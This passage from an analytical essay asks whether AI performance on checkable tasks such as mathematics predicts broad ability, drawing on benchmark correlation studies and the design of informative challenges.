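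AI did less well where nobody can write down the goal so precisely, as in Hong's trial of leading models on Epoch's own work. Mathematics has a similar gap. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying, after the company's results that summer, that "we still haven't solved math", because its model wasn't building new branches of the subject. He said this before the October results and the Riemann proof, but the distinction is still useful because no software can certify that a new branch is worth having.

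Robotics is difficult for another reason. The results are easy to check, since anyone can see whether a robot has broken a plate, but each attempt takes time and equipment, so practice is much more expensive than it is for a model that writes proofs. Robots could do well-defined factory jobs in 2026, as some had for decades. Walking into a stranger's home and making a pot of coffee, a test of AGI often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, is much harder. The Riemann proof is very weak evidence about when a robot will pass that test.

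None of this rules out Yudkowsky's fear. An AI that is excellent at checkable work but mediocre at other work could still speed up AI research, and the resulting models might be good at both.

### Do scores in one field predict scores in another?

Developers run the same models on many benchmarks, which provides some direct evidence of how far ability carries over. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks. For each pair, it ranked the models by their scores on each benchmark and calculated how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a model that does well in one category usually does well in others.

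Other studies found much the same. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study of 591 models on twelve tests, in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73, but notes that the number of further factors researchers find depends partly on their rule for keeping them. The paper's own two kinds of test give conflicting results for benchmarks of economically valuable work, so it is unclear how separate the ability to do such work is from other abilities.

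The exceptions matter when we ask about a particular field. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) estimated an ability for each of 56 subjects and measured how far it departed from general ability. The median departure was 0.106 (0 means none), but the most distinctive subject reached 0.749. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component in the scores and a smaller one that was barely distinguishable from noise. Models high on the smaller component, typically Anthropic's, were good at working as agents but bad at vision and mathematics. A year later, one of Anthropic's models helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a model family's weaknesses may not last.

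The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Epoch AI itself warns that comparing models across many years inflates them, because a new model beats an old one at almost anything. Suppose two old models score 15 and 25 on mathematics and 25 and 15 on writing, while two new ones score 75 and 85 on mathematics and 85 and 75 on writing. Within each generation, the model that scores higher on mathematics scores lower on writing, yet the correlation across all four models is 0.95.

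A correlation also doesn't measure how far AI has come in the second field. If four successive models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on mathematics and 1, 2, 3 and 4 on household chores, the correlation is perfect even though the last model is still very bad at chores. Nearly all the benchmarks in these studies use tasks that are practical to mark, which leaves out much of what people mean by broad ability.

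*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single capability number. It finds that this number predicts most benchmark scores well, but acknowledges that it can't fully describe what a model can do. A forecaster who learns that a new model is far better at mathematics should expect it to be somewhat better at most other computer-based work, with a wide margin of error. The scores give almost no guidance about fields without benchmarks.

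### Choosing a challenge in advance

A forecaster can avoid much of this trouble by choosing a challenge before anyone has completed it. The table shows how much a person who initially sees a 20% chance that broad ability is near would learn from each of four kinds of challenge.

| Kind of challenge | Chance of success if it is near | Chance if it isn't | Forecast after success | Forecast after failure |
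|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for narrow systems too | 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% |
| Some cheap routes | 80% | 40% | 33% | 8% |
| Too hard for almost any system | 5% | 0.5% | 71% | 19% |
| Feasible with broad ability, few cheap routes | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |

We learn almost nothing from the third kind while it remains unsolved, though it is tempting to use because it is famous and a success would be dramatic. The Riemann hypothesis was like this for most of its history. The last kind is informative whether or not AI succeeds. It should be a task that most competent adults can do, or that an expert can do in a reasonable time, so that we would expect a broadly capable system to manage it.

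Preventing shortcuts is harder. Organisers can ask a clever sceptic to look for them before the test begins, and take the answer more seriously than the Winograd designers took Hofstadter's. They can also require that the system has had no special training for the task. Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any large set of small questions of one type can test common sense, since someone can always build a similar set to train on. They suggest broader tasks, such as answering free-form questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. These are harder to mark, so the organisers will need human judges who don't know whose work they are reading.

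Even a well-designed challenge tests only a small part of what we care about. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and testing versatility takes several tasks from fields where the shortcuts are different. If a system would have an 80% chance of solving each of three challenges with the broad ability and a 40% chance without it, solving all three would have a likelihood ratio of 8, enough to raise a 20% forecast to 67%. This calculation works only if a shortcut to one challenge doesn't help with the others, so three famous conjectures would be a poor choice. A better set might ask one system to prove a new theorem, plan a real couple's wedding within their budget, and direct a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.
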